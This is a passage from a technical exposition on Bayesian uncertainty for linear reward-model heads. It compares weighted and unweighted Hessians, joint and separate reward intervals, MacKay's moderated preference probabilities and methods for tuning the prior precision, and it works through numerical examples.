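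The reason for the change is speed. When a new label arrives, θ_MAP moves, and all the weights in H move with it. V doesn't depend on θ, so a new comparison only adds one term, ddᵀ. The inverse is just as easy to update with the Sherman–Morrison formula:

(V + ddᵀ)⁻¹ = V⁻¹ − (V⁻¹d)(V⁻¹d)ᵀ / (1 + dᵀV⁻¹d).

In the running example, V⁻¹ starts at the prior variance, 1. The first comparison reduces it to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, the second to 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, and the tenth to 1/11. With 4,096 weights, an update takes about 67 million arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth as many as a new inversion. The formula is less useful for H, because correcting 62,000 changed weights one at a time would take about four times as much work as recomputing H and inverting it.

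The formula also gives the expected reduction in the variance of the margin from a comparison. If the variance is u² = dᵀV⁻¹d before the comparison, it is u²/(1 + u²) afterwards. A variance of 1 falls to 0.5, while a variance of 0.01 barely changes. With the weight w included, the variance would fall to u²/(1 + wu²), so for a tie, where w = 0.25, a variance of 1 would fall only to 0.8.

Another advantage of V is that it doesn't depend on the labels, so a developer can work out how a batch of comparisons will change V before any annotator sees them. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that recent papers have adapted D-optimal design to preference data in several ways. D-optimal design chooses the data that maximize the determinant of a matrix such as V, which makes the volume of the uncertain region small. Finding the best batch exactly is a hard combinatorial problem.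 *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the fact that the logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns. Adding feature vectors one at a time, always choosing the one that increases the logarithm most, therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

However, V gives error bars that are too small in every direction that the comparisons cover. No w exceeds 1/4, so V overstates the curvature from the data at least fourfold in these directions. Where the data dominate the prior, the standard deviation is therefore at most half its proper value. At a typical margin of 2, V overstates the curvature by a factor of 9.5, and the standard deviation is about a third of its proper value. In directions without data, V and H both give the prior variance.

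| Wins | λ | Mode | w | H | Standard deviation | V | Standard deviation from V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 3.50 | 0.535 | 11 | 0.302 |
| 8 of 10 | 1 | 0.897 | 0.206 | 3.06 | 0.572 | 11 | 0.302 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 2.37 | 0.650 | 11 | 0.302 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.01 | 5.25 | 0.0052 | 0.062 | 4.01 | 10.01 | 0.316 |

The flaw is worst in the last row. The comparisons there are separable, so they hardly limit the size of the weight, and the weighted Hessian gives a standard deviation of 4.01. The unweighted matrix gives 5.25 ± 0.32, which would wrongly imply that the weight is known precisely.

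No single factor can correct this either, because the correction needed differs between directions. *RewardUQ* applies a factor of 0.5, which makes the error bars even narrower. In a well-measured direction, the resulting error bar is at most about a quarter of the Laplace standard deviation, leaving aside the scaling of the penalty.

A better compromise is to give every comparison the same, more realistic weight of ¼. The resulting matrix, λI + ¼Σdᵢdᵢᵀ, allows the same fast updates as V and still never gives a wider error bar than H. In the running example it equals 3.5, which gives a standard deviation of 0.535. This is 6% too small, compared with 47% for V. The matrix does badly only where most margins are large, as in the last row of the table.

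For a linear head on a fixed dataset, including the weights takes so little computation that there's little reason to leave them out. *RewardUQ* says that it drops them to keep its evaluation practical, and points to the computation needed to recompute H in active learning, where new labels keep arriving. But its own experiments train on fixed datasets, so they need H only once per trained model. If the 62,000 pairs in UltraFeedback have responses of about 500 tokens each, including the prompt, computing the embeddings with a model of 0.6 billion parameters takes around a million times as many operations as computing the weighted sum.

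### What bandit theory says about the two matrices

The choice between H and V also arises in logistic bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks an option with feature vector x and sees a yes-or-no outcome, which is yes with probability σ(θᵀx). The learner tries to find good options in few rounds. The likelihood has the same form as for a reward model, with x in place of d. However, Das and colleagues point out that their problem doesn't reduce to a standard logistic bandit, because annotators compare two responses to the same prompt.

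Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020) study both matrices in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*. They define κ as the largest value of 1/σ′ over the allowed options and weights, which is one divided by the smallest possible curvature weight. κ is at least 4 and grows exponentially with the largest margin. In their online advertising example, if a user clicks with probability 0.001, κ is about 1,000.

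Every weight is at least 1/κ, so the variance from H can be at most κ times the variance from V (Faury and colleagues use κλI instead of λI in V, which makes the comparison exact for the prior's part as well). To provide a guarantee, a method that uses V has to allow for this worst case everywhere. The error bars in earlier work grew in proportion to κ. Faury and colleagues reduce this to √κ with a sharper inequality, but when κ is 1,000 the bars are still about 32 times wider, even for options where σ is steep and the extra width is unnecessary.

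They call H "much better-suited" than V to measuring distances between parameters, because it uses the slope of σ at the margins that actually occur. Their best algorithm uses H for the main part of its error bar and V only for a correction that shrinks quickly. Its regret, the total shortfall compared with always picking the best option, grows roughly as √T over T rounds, and κ appears only in a term that grows as the square of log T. However, the algorithm is harder to compute. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026), a later paper on logistic bandits, criticizes it for having to solve a non-convex optimization problem and proposes an algorithm that doesn't.

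The bandit results sometimes used to justify V give it only limited support. In the theory, V comes with a factor of κ or √κ that makes its error bars too wide. Reward-model papers that omit this factor get error bars that are too narrow. In both cases, V does not account for the slope of σ at the margins in question.

Das and colleagues say that replacing H with V doesn't affect their theoretical result. This is plausible because their proof already moves from H to V, which introduces a factor of √κ, so a learner that picks comparisons with V from the start can reach a bound of the same form. But the bound concerns the quality of the final policy, and it doesn't imply that √(dᵀV⁻¹d) is a sensible standard deviation for the margin.

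Das and colleagues also explain why κ is harder to avoid for reward models than for bandits. A bandit's regret is measured in probabilities, so if an option succeeds 99.9% of the time, it makes little difference whether its margin is 7 or 9, because σ is flat there. Das and colleagues instead measure the shortfall in rewards, where the difference between 7 and 9 is still 2, and they believe that the factor √κ is then unavoidable. Error bars on rewards are affected in the same way. They have to be wide to be accurate where the data consist mostly of lopsided comparisons, because these give little information about the size of a reward difference.

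### Memory, time and the Cholesky factor

For a linear head, the exact Hessian takes little time and memory to compute. The table gives both for 62,000 comparisons, assuming double-precision numbers (8 bytes each) and a processor that does 100 billion operations per second, a speed that a desktop computer can reach.

| Length of embedding | Memory for H | Computing the weighted sum | Cholesky factorization |
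|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 MB | 0.6 s | 0.003 s |
| 4,096 | 134 MB | 10 s | 0.2 s |
| 5,000 | 200 MB | 16 s | 0.4 s |

Memory grows with the square of the embedding's length D. So does the time for the sum, which also grows with the number of comparisons. The factorization takes about D³/3 operations however many comparisons there are. The stored feature differences take more room than H itself, about 2 GB for 62,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers, but a program can read them in batches and add up the contributions. For the 512-parameter head in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, H takes only 2 MB. (The calculation becomes impossible for all the weights of a language model, and even adapters need approximations.)

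The formulas contain H⁻¹, but a program seldom needs to compute it. The usual method is to find the Cholesky factor, a lower triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = H. To get the variance of θᵀa for any vector a, one solves Lv = a for v, which is quick because L is triangular, and adds up the squares of the entries of v:

aᵀH⁻¹a = ‖L⁻¹a‖² = ‖v‖².

In the running example, L is √3.06 = 1.749, so a = 1 gives v = 0.572, the same standard deviation as before. Each such calculation takes about D² operations, or 17 million for 4,096 weights. Computing an explicit inverse would take about three times as long as computing the factor. Rounding errors also affect the inverse more and can even make a small variance come out negative, which can't happen when the variance is computed from the factor as a sum of squares.

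The same factor L can be used to draw samples from the Gaussian. If ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, then θ_MAP + L⁻ᵀε has covariance exactly H⁻¹. The factorization also checks that H is positive definite, because it fails if any eigenvalue is zero or negative. The wrong sign in front of λI would often make it fail.

Double precision is worth its extra memory. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so near one million, neighbouring numbers are 0.06 apart. If a diagonal entry of the weighted sum is that large, adding the prior's λ = 0.01 to it in single precision changes nothing. Rounding errors about as large as that spacing can also exceed λ in the directions that the comparisons leave undetermined, where λ should set the variance. L-BFGS users need to compute H separately, since the optimizer's rough estimate of the curvature is good enough for finding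 the mode but not for the covariance.

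## Uncertainty about a reward and about a preference

The Gaussian N(θ_MAP, H⁻¹) describes the weights, but users of a reward model care about rewards. For a linear head the step from one to the other is short. A reward is a weighted sum of the entries of θ, so if θ is Gaussian, the reward is too. Its mean is θ_MAPᵀz, the score that the model would give without any error bar. Its variance is the posterior average of (zᵀ(θ − θ_MAP))², and taking the fixed vector z outside the average leaves the covariance matrix in the middle:

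Var[r(x, y)] = zᵀH⁻¹z.

Now take two responses to the same prompt, with embeddings z and z′. The same θ scores both, so the difference between their rewards is θᵀ(z − z′), and its variance is

(z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′) = zᵀH⁻¹z + z′ᵀH⁻¹z′ − 2zᵀH⁻¹z′.

The last term is twice the covariance of the two rewards. It tends to be large when the two answers have similar embeddings, as answers to the same question usually do.

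This has not shown up in the running example so far because the response without the worked example had the embedding 0, so its reward was exactly 0, with no uncertainty. Suppose instead that every embedding also contains a constant 1. Response A, with a worked example, becomes (1, 1), and response B, without one, becomes (1, 0). Every feature difference is now (0, 1) or (0, −1), so the ten comparisons give no information about the first weight, which keeps its prior mean of 0 and prior variance of 1. The second weight still has mode 0.897 and variance 0.327. The rewards are still 0.897 and 0, and the model still gives A a 71% chance of being preferred.

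However, the constant makes both rewards look much more uncertain, without affecting the choice between them. The variance is 1 + 0.327 for A and 1 for B, so the standard deviations are 1.15 and 1. The covariance of the two rewards is 1, so the variance of their difference is 1.327 + 1 − 2 = 0.327, and its standard deviation is 0.572, as before.

### Directions that comparisons cannot measure

Let q be a unit vector orthogonal to every feature difference in the training data, so that the posterior variance along q is still the prior variance, 1/λ. This direction contributes (qᵀz)²/λ to the variance of a single reward and (qᵀ(z − z′))²/λ to the variance of a difference between two rewards. The second contribution is zero if both responses have the same component along q.

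Features that depend only on the prompt behave like the constant, so their weights stay exactly as uncertain as the prior made them.

The size of the shared component is arbitrary, and it can dominate the standard deviation of a single reward. With a constant of 10 instead of 1, the standard deviations are 10.02 for A and 10 for B, while that of the difference is still 0.572. Someone who used the single-reward standard deviations to look for poorly supported responses would mostly be measuring the length of the shared part of the embedding.

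The difference between two rewards keeps the uncertainty that matters for choosing between the responses. Suppose a response C has a slightly fuller worked example, which counts as 1.1, and a table, which no response in the ten comparisons had. With a third number for tables, the embeddings are A = (1, 1, 0), B = (1, 0, 0) and C = (1, 1.1, 1). The weight for tables has mean 0 and variance 1. C's reward is 0.987, which is 0.090 more than A's, but the standard deviation of that difference is 1.00. The constant cancels, but the uncertainty about tables remains, as it should, because a dislike of tables would be a reason to choose A.

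The same conclusion follows in classical statistics, without a prior. Liu and colleagues describe how statisticians derive confidence intervals for contrasts (differences between scores) from the large-sample distribution of the maximum-likelihood estimate. In the running example, that estimate is 1.386 and the curvature is 1.6, so the 95% interval for the difference between A and B runs from −0.16 to 2.94. No such interval exists for the reward of A alone, because the data contain no information about the constant's weight. The Laplace approximation does give A's reward an error bar, but about three quarters of the variance comes from the prior.

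Rewards for answers to different prompts are harder to compare. The constant still cancels in their difference, but the prompt features don't, and their weights are known only from the prior. The comparisons therefore give little support for using a fixed threshold, such as discarding every response with a reward below 0.

### Bounds from two intervals and from one

*RewardUQ* starts by giving each response's reward an interval r ± βu, where u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z) for the Bayesian head and the positive number β sets the width. For a Gaussian, β = 1 gives a 68% interval and β = 1.96 gives a 95% interval. The factor of 0.5 that the paper applies to its Bayesian head is a choice of β that gives a 38% interval.

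The paper then combines the two intervals into bounds on the preference probability. The upper bound assumes that y has the highest reward in its interval and y′ the lowest, and the lower bound assumes the opposite:

upper = σ((r + βu) − (r′ − βu′)), lower = σ((r − βu) − (r′ + βu′)).

The alternative is to compute a single interval for the margin. The margin has posterior mean μ = r − r′ and standard deviation s = √((z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′)), so the interval μ ± βs gives the bounds σ(μ − βs) and σ(μ + βs) on the preference probability. Since σ is increasing, these bounds contain the preference probability exactly when the interval contains the margin, so both have the same posterior probability of being correct.

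For A against B with β = 1, the two methods give:

| Method | Margin, lower | Margin, upper | Preference for A, lower | Preference for A, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate intervals | −1.26 | 3.05 | 22% | 95% |
| Joint posterior | 0.33 | 1.47 | 58% | 81% |

The separate intervals can never give the narrower result. With the Cholesky factor L of H, each response has a vector a = L⁻¹z whose length is u, and the standard deviation of the margin is the length of a − a′. The triangle inequality says that

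s = ‖a − a′‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖a′‖ = u + u′.

Both methods center their interval on μ, so at the same β the interval built from separate intervals always contains the other. The two intervals are equal only if one of the vectors is zero or the vectors point in exactly opposite directions. They were equal in the one-number version of the example because B's embedding was zero.

*RewardUQ* describes its bounds as using the largest and smallest plausible margins, but its upper bound can combine two rewards that are each plausible alone but that no plausible θ produces together. For B's reward to be −1, the weight of the constant must be −1. For A's reward to also be 2.05, the weight of the worked example must be 3.05, which is 3.8 posterior standard deviations above its mode.

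An even clearer case is a response compared with an exact copy of itself. The rewards are equal under every θ, so the preference probability is 50% with no uncertainty. For A, calculating this probability from the separate intervals with β = 1 gives a range of 9% to 91%.

Reducing β doesn't correct the separate intervals for every pair, because their excess width varies between pairs. They are 3.8 times too wide for A against B, 2.7 times too wide for A against C, and infinitely too wide for a response and its copy. The excess is smallest when the two responses have little in common, so a β that suited such pairs would still make the intervals far too wide for close variants of one answer.

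Some methods add the two variances instead, which treats the rewards as independent and gives a standard deviation of 1.53 for A and B. *RewardUQ* discusses an alternative model in which addition is correct, because each reward has its own independent Gaussian noise. Addition is generally wrong for posterior uncertainty, because both rewards depend on the same uncertain weights. If the rewards are negatively correlated, adding the variances makes the error bar on their difference too narrow.

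The choice also affects how *RewardUQ* evaluates its models. It counts a prediction as confident if the two reward intervals don't overlap. In the example, they overlap unless β is below 0.42, so the preference for A counts as unconfident even at β = 0.5. Under the joint posterior, the margin's interval excludes zero up to β = 1.57. With the same covariance matrix and β, the joint method would therefore label at least as many predictions confident, and probably many more. The paper's calibration measure for bounds doesn't detect the excess width, because it only penalizes an upper bound below the observed frequency or a lower bound above it. Bounds of 0% and 100% would score perfectly.

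*RewardUQ* uses an unweighted Hessian, which narrows the error bars but doesn't make up for this excess width. With this Hessian, the separate error bars for A and B still add up to 2.04, because most of their width comes from the constant.

A joint bound takes little more computation than separate bounds. Both methods solve for a = L⁻¹z once per response. The separate method stores only the length of a, whereas the joint method stores the whole vector. The standard deviation of the difference between two responses' rewards is then the length of the difference between their vectors. For 16 responses and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the vectors take up half a megabyte.

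Separate intervals remain useful when an ensemble reports only a mean and a spread for each response. Their bounds are valid however the rewards are correlated, though wider than necessary. If the ensemble keeps each member's scores, it can give tighter bounds by computing the spread of the members' score differences, which also removes any constant offset between members.

### Averaging the preference probability

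The 71% for A is the probability at θ_MAP, which MacKay argued for replacing with an average over the posterior. As the notes from the University of Edinburgh point out, the weights enter only through one inner product, so an integral over thousands of dimensions reduces to one over a single Gaussian quantity, here the margin:

P(y ≻ y′ | D) ≈ ∫ σ(t) N(t; μ, s²) dt.

This integral has no exact formula, but a computer can evaluate it almost instantly. For A against B it is 0.698, less than 0.710, because σ flattens as the margin grows. Moving the margin one standard deviation above its mean raises the probability by 0.10, and moving it one below lowers the probability by 0.13.

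MacKay proposed a simple approximation to the integral and called its effect "moderation". The formula, which the Edinburgh notes also call the probit approximation, is

P(y ≻ y′ | D) ≈ σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)).

The approximation replaces the logistic function σ(t) with a cumulative normal distribution Φ(ct), so that the integral can be solved exactly. At zero, σ(t) has slope 1/4 and Φ(ct) has slope c/√(2π), so the slopes match if c² = π/8. Φ(ct) is the probability that a standard normal variable ε is less than ct, so averaging over t gives the probability that ε − ct is negative when both ε and t are random. Since ε − ct is Gaussian with mean −cμ and variance 1 + c²s², this probability is Φ(cμ/√(1 + c²s²)). Converting Φ back to σ gives σ(μ/√(1 + πs²/8)). In the example, s² = 0.327 and the denominator is 1.062, so the margin shrinks from 0.897 to 0.844 and the probability is 0.699.

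The correction matters more for responses that go beyond the training data. If a response has ten times as much of the feature as A and is again compared with B, the mean margin is 8.97, which gives a preference probability of 99.99% at the mode. But the standard deviation is also ten times larger, at 5.72, and the formula gives 92%. Numerical integration gives 93%, so the formula's result is somewhat too low here. However strong the feature becomes, the exact average can't exceed 94%, because the ten comparisons leave a 6% posterior probability that the feature's weight is negative, meaning that annotators dislike it.

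A third way to compute the average is to draw θ from the Gaussian many times and take the mean of σ(θᵀ(z − z′)) over the draws. With 1,000 draws, the standard error in the example is 0.004, about twice the error of MacKay's formula, so there is little reason to sample for a single pair. Sampling is useful for questions about several responses at once, such as the probability that a given response is the best of sixteen. Each draw of θ must then score all the responses, because drawing a new θ for each response would treat the rewards as independent. For A against B, this would lower the averaged probability to about 0.66.

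*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) found that such correlations matter in practice. It applied the Laplace approximation to a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and compared four ways of averaging predictions on six common-sense reasoning tasks. Sampling with the full covariance between the answer options' scores consistently gave the highest accuracy. Sampling with only the variances was sometimes worse, as was an extension of MacKay's formula to several options. The paper attributes this to the missing covariances. MacKay's formula doesn't have this weakness for a pair of responses if s² is the variance of the difference, which already includes the covariance.

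An averaged probability of 0.699 could also come from a margin known to be exactly 0.844. The two cases differ in how much the preference probability varies across the posterior. In the example, the preference probability has a standard deviation of 0.114, so its variance is 0.013. The total variance of the next label is 0.698 × 0.302 = 0.211, so about 6% of it is epistemic and the rest is aleatoric.

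This spread cannot exceed s/4, because σ has a slope of at most 1/4. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses the same argument with a looser bound, that a change in the weights changes a preference probability by no more than it changes the margin. In the paper's linear Bradley–Terry case, the covariance matrix is built from feature differences, as H is.

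The variance of the reward difference, or margin, and the variance of the preference probability can favour different comparisons for labelling. Liu and colleagues list the posterior variance of the margin as a common criterion for choosing comparisons to label. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* instead picks a leading response by sampling from the posterior and, in its exploratory mode, pairs it with the rival for which the preference probability has the largest variance. A margin of 5 ± 2 is more uncertain than a margin of 0 ± 1, but its one-standard-deviation range of probabilities is only 95% to 99.9%, compared with 27% to 73% for the near tie, so the variance of the probability favours labelling the near tie.

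### When uncertainty changes a ranking

Averaging never changes which of two responses the model favours. In MacKay's formula this is obvious, since dividing μ by a positive number can't change its sign. It also holds for the exact integral over the Gaussian. For every t above zero, σ(t) and σ(−t) lie equally far from one half on opposite sides. If μ is positive, the Gaussian gives the margin t more density than −t, so the average lies above one half. (The argument relies on the Gaussian's symmetry, which the exact posterior need not have.)

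With three responses, the ranking can depend on which comparison is used. C has an averaged probability of 52% of beating A. Against B, the probabilities at the mode are 73% for C and 71% for A, but after averaging they are 69% and 70%. C's probability falls more because its advantage depends on an untested feature, so ranking responses by their averaged chance of beating a fixed rival such as B would put A first. Averaging therefore penalizes uncertain responses somewhat, but only in comparisons with a third response.

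A penalty on uncertainty can reverse even a direct comparison. Yang and colleagues subtract either k times the standard deviation or k times the variance from each single reward before they rank responses in best-of-n sampling. With the standard deviation and k = 1, A scores 0.897 − 1.152 = −0.26 and C scores 0.987 − 1.548 = −0.56, so A moves ahead of C. Any k above 0.23 reverses the order.

A penalty of k standard deviations can reverse a ranking only if the margin is within k standard deviations of zero. By the triangle inequality, the standard deviations of two rewards differ by at most s, the standard deviation of their margin, so the penalty can close a gap of at most ks. A variance penalty has no such guarantee, because its strength depends on the scale of the rewards. With a variance penalty, it takes a k of 2.74 to rank B above A, but only 0.27 to rank B above the response with ten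 times as much of the feature, even though both margins are 1.57 standard deviations from zero.

The variance penalty has an advantage over the standard-deviation penalty when the embeddings contain a constant. The constant adds the same amount to every response's variance, and this amount cancels when the penalized rewards are compared. It doesn't cancel when the penalty uses standard deviations, because of the square root. Without a constant, the standard-deviation penalty puts B above A once k exceeds 1.57. With a constant of 1, k must exceed 5.9, and with a constant of 10, it must exceed 55. A developer who reused k from another reward model could find that the penalty had almost no effect.

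Measuring each reward relative to a reference response to the same prompt removes this dependence. The penalized score becomes the mean improvement over the reference minus k times the standard deviation of that improvement. With B as the reference and k = 1, A scores 0.897 − 0.572 = 0.33, B scores 0 and C scores 0.987 − 1.181 = −0.19. C now ranks below B. It ranked above B when the penalty was applied to single rewards, where B scored −1 only because of the constant.

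The result still depends on the reference. The reference has no uncertainty relative to itself, so the penalty is always lower for responses that resemble it. A sensible reference is the average embedding of several responses from the language model before optimization. The penalty then applies to departures from the model's existing behaviour only to the extent that the comparisons leave their value uncertain.

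## Choosing the strength of the ℓ2 penalty

Every error bar so far depends on the prior precision λ, which is 1 in the running example. λ is hard to choose because it both shrinks the mode towards zero and, by itself, determines the variance, 1/λ, in directions that the comparisons don't cover.

With plenty of data, the second effect is much larger than the first. Suppose the feature in the running example won 800 of 1,000 comparisons and none of the responses contained a table, so the weight for tables is unmeasured. Raising λ from 0.1 to 10 moves the mode of the feature's weight from 1.385 to 1.307 and its standard deviation from 0.079 to 0.075. The standard deviation of the table's weight falls from 3.16 to 0.32. If the table's weight were one standard deviation above zero, a table would multiply a response's odds of being preferred by 24 at λ = 0.1 and by 1.4 at λ = 10. Someone who tuned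 λ for accuracy would see no difference between the two values and might pick either.

### Searching on held-out comparisons

The simplest method is to set some comparisons aside, fit the head on the rest for each λ on a grid, such as powers of ten, and keep the λ whose fit best predicts the held-out labels. Each prompt should be in only one of the two sets, or the test will be too easy. For a linear head, Newton's method can start from the previous mode and reach the next in a few steps, so with 62,000 comparisons and 4,096 weights, ten values of λ take about five minutes on the desktop computer assumed earlier.

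Accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward, is the wrong score for this search. It depends only on the sign of each margin, and averaging over the Gaussian never changes that sign. Two models with the same mode therefore have the same accuracy, even if their covariances differ. In the running example, every λ gives a positive mode, so every λ gives the same accuracy.

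The log-likelihood of the held-out labels is a better score if it uses the averaged preference probability rather than the probability at the mode. Suppose that annotators generally prefer the feature 80% of the time. After the ten comparisons, MacKay's formula gives an averaged probability of 76.5% for λ = 0.1 and 69.9% for λ = 1. The expected log-likelihoods per comparison are −0.504 and −0.527. With about 140 held-out comparisons, the difference would be two standard errors from zero.

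Calibration error measures the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It is a useful check but a poor target to minimize, because a model that gives every response the same reward predicts 50% for every pair and is perfectly calibrated if each pair is counted in both orders. *RewardUQ* first excludes settings that fail a calibration error threshold, then ranks the rest by another score.

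Even the log-likelihood misses one effect of λ. If two responses differ only in that one has a table, the averaged probability is 50% whatever λ is, because the table's weight is as likely to be negative as positive. But λ does affect how likely several such labels are to agree. Two annotators who each judge such a pair make the same choice about tables with probability 59% under λ = 1 and 92% under λ = 0.01. Capturing this effect requires scoring the labels jointly, by predicting the first, updating the posterior on it, predicting the second, and so on. The held-out set also has to contain such pairs, which is unlikely if it comes from the same source as the training data.

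*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021), a review of Laplace approximations for neural networks, describes a related problem. In earlier work, tuning the prior on held-out log-likelihood tended to leave classifiers overconfident on outliers. The proposed remedy adds a second term to the score, which rewards high-entropy predictions (close to 50% when there are two options) on a set of outliers. For a reward model, this term would generally lower λ, by an amount that depends on the outliers and the term's weight, both of which the developer has to choose.

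### The marginal likelihood

The second method needs no held-out data. It applies the joint score to the training comparisons themselves, starting from the prior. The product of the successive predictions is the probability that the model gives to all the observed choices before seeing any of them:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ.

One picks the λ that maximizes the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. The marginal likelihood equals the constant Z from Bayes' rule multiplied by (λ/2π)^(k/2), the factor that makes the prior over k weights integrate to 1. That factor depends on λ, so one can't drop it here.

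The Laplace approximation gives a formula for the integral. Near the mode, with δ = θ − θ_MAP, the integrand is approximately

p(D | θ_MAP) · (λ/2π)^(k/2) · exp(−(λ/2)‖θ_MAP‖²) · exp(−½δᵀHδ).

Only the last factor depends on δ, and its integral is (2π)^(k/2)/√(det H). The powers of 2π cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

log p(D) ≈ log p(D | θ_MAP) − (λ/2)‖θ_MAP‖² + (k/2) log λ − ½ log det H.

The first term measures how well the mode fits the comparisons, and the others penalize complexity. If s₁, …, s_k are the eigenvalues of the data's contribution to H, the last two terms sum to −½Σⱼ log(1 + sⱼ/λ). The prior standard deviation along the jth eigenvector is √(1 + sⱼ/λ) times the posterior one, so this sum measures how much the comparisons have narrowed the distribution. A very broad prior gives a low marginal likelihood because most of its probability lies on weights that fit badly.

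For the ten comparisons of the running example, the terms are as follows, with rounding.

| λ | Mode | Fit | Size of the weight | Narrowing | log p(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.307 | −5.01 | −0.09 | −1.44 | −6.53 |
| 1 | 0.897 | −5.21 | −0.40 | −0.56 | −6.18 |
| 10 | 0.240 | −6.28 | −0.29 | −0.11 | −6.68 |

As λ grows, the weight approaches zero, every prediction approaches 50%, and the total approaches 10 log ½ = −6.93. The best λ is about 0.64, but the evidence for it is weak. The data are only 1.4 times as probable under λ = 1 as under λ = 0.1, because a single weight gives little information about the typical size of weights.

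A direction without data contributes nothing to the formula, because its eigenvalue is zero, which makes its logarithmic term zero, and the mode has no component along it. Maximizing the marginal likelihood therefore sets λ using only the directions that the comparisons cover, and the same λ is applied to the rest. That is reasonable if annotators care about unfamiliar features roughly as much as about familiar ones, but the comparisons provide no evidence on whether they do.

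### The effective number of parameters

MacKay's procedure finds λ without a grid. Hold the mode and the data's curvature fixed, and differentiate the formula with respect to λ. The derivative is zero when

λ‖θ_MAP‖² = γ, where γ = Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ) = k − λ tr(H⁻¹),

and tr(H⁻¹) is the sum of the posterior variances of the weights. MacKay called γ the effective number of well-determined parameters. A direction adds nearly 1 to it if the comparisons determine the weight, nearly 0 if the prior does, and ½ if s equals λ. The update is

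λ_new = γ / ‖θ_MAP‖².

After each update, one finds the new mode, recomputes H and repeats. The prior variance 1/λ becomes the sum of the squared weights divided by γ, the effective number of weights that the data determine. Dividing by γ rather than by the total number of weights matters when weights outnumber comparisons. With 500 comparisons and 4,096 weights, γ is at most 500, so dividing by 4,096 would make the prior variance at least eight times too small. It would count thousands of weights that the data don't determine as if they had been measured to be zero.

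In the running example, γ is 0.67 at λ = 1, and the updates take λ to 0.84, 0.79 and 0.77 before it settles at 0.76. This differs from 0.64 because the update leaves out the change in the curvature weights when the mode moves, but log p(D) differs by only 0.004 between the two values of λ.

The method is less reliable when the comparisons are separable. If the response with the feature wins all ten comparisons, the exact marginal likelihood keeps rising towards one half as λ falls to zero, so no value of λ maximises it. MacKay's update still settles near 0.05, which is an artefact of the approximation. A developer with a few hundred labels and a long embedding therefore has reason to distrust a λ chosen this way.

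### Tuning λ after training

MacKay's procedure finds a new mode after every update of λ, which takes too much compute for a large network. The usual shortcut keeps the trained weights and changes λ only in the covariance. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) studies this setting, where the aim is to get calibrated error bars without changing the network's weights.

For most uses, Daxberger and colleagues recommend training the network as usual, applying the approximation to the last layer only, and then choosing λ by marginal likelihood. In their image classification tests, tuning λ during training worked reliably only when the approximation covered all the weights. They suggest that option when no trained network or validation data are available.

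The shortcut can fail because its formula for log p(D) assumes that the trained weights are at a mode of the posterior. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, found that the estimate deteriorates badly when the weights aren't at a mode, as happens when developers stop training early. In a small regression problem, the chosen λ gave error bars wider than the spread of the data. Normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal values, cause another problem. The overall size of the weights before such a layer doesn't affect the network's output, so shrinking them always lowers the penalty without changing the fit, and the loss has no minimum.

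In the running example, λ depends on when training stops. If an optimizer reaches the unpenalized estimate of 1.386 and the weight stays there, maximizing the formula gives λ = 0.41. If gradient descent stops after two steps, at 0.496, it gives λ = 2.1. The second weight is small only because training was short, but maximizing the formula sets λ as if weights were small in general. As a result, the same ten comparisons give a standard deviation of 0.68 instead of 1.55 for an unmeasured feature, such as a table.

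Antorán and colleagues propose replacing the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. The loss of this linear model is convex and has a proper minimum, so one can alternate between finding that minimum and updating λ. The error bars are still centered on the original network's predictions. On handwritten digits, with a 46,000-parameter ResNet (a type of image network) and a single λ, this reduced the test loss from 0.252 to 0.017. Both versions had the same mean outputs, so the whole improvement came from the error bars. For a ResNet with 23 million parameters on small photographs, the loss fell from 0.570 to 0.190. Training the original network for longer widened the gap between the two methods' predictions.

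For a reward model with frozen embeddings, the head is already the linear model, so there is little reason to use the shortcut. A developer who needs to keep the existing scores, perhaps because other software depends on them, can still take λ and H from the refitted head and center the error bars on the existing scores.

Even at the minimum, the best value of λ also depends on the scale of the weights. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, examine networks in which one can double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out without changing any prediction. In their smallest example, which has two weights, the formula for the best λ gives 0.49 when both weights are 1 and the data have a precision of 10. Doubling one weight and halving the other gives 0.23, although the function is the same. They address this by converting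 the network to a standard form, which balances incoming and outgoing weights, before choosing λ.

A linear head has a simpler version of this problem. Multiplying one entry of every embedding by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves the rewards unchanged, but the penalty on that weight falls by a factor of 100. Rescaling each entry of the feature differences to a common spread before fitting removes this dependence on scale, except for entries that never vary. Multiplying all the entries by the same factor c multiplies the best λ by c² and leaves the error bars unchanged. A λ copied from a model with larger or smaller embeddings will therefore usually be wrong.

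### Rescaling the error bars instead

Multiplying every error bar by the width factor β is easier than retuning λ because it needs no new fit, but it doesn't change the ratio between the error bars in two directions. The error bar in an unmeasured direction is √(1 + s/λ) times the error bar in a direction with eigenvalue s. If the measured direction has 800 wins in 1,000 comparisons, this ratio is 40 for λ = 0.1 and 4.2 for λ = 10.

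Using β is equivalent to multiplying the covariance H⁻¹ by β², which divides both the data's curvature and the prior precision by β². With β = 2, each comparison counts a quarter as much. This correction is sensible if the labels are less informative than the model assumes, for example because one annotator judged many near-duplicate pairs and the labels aren't independent.

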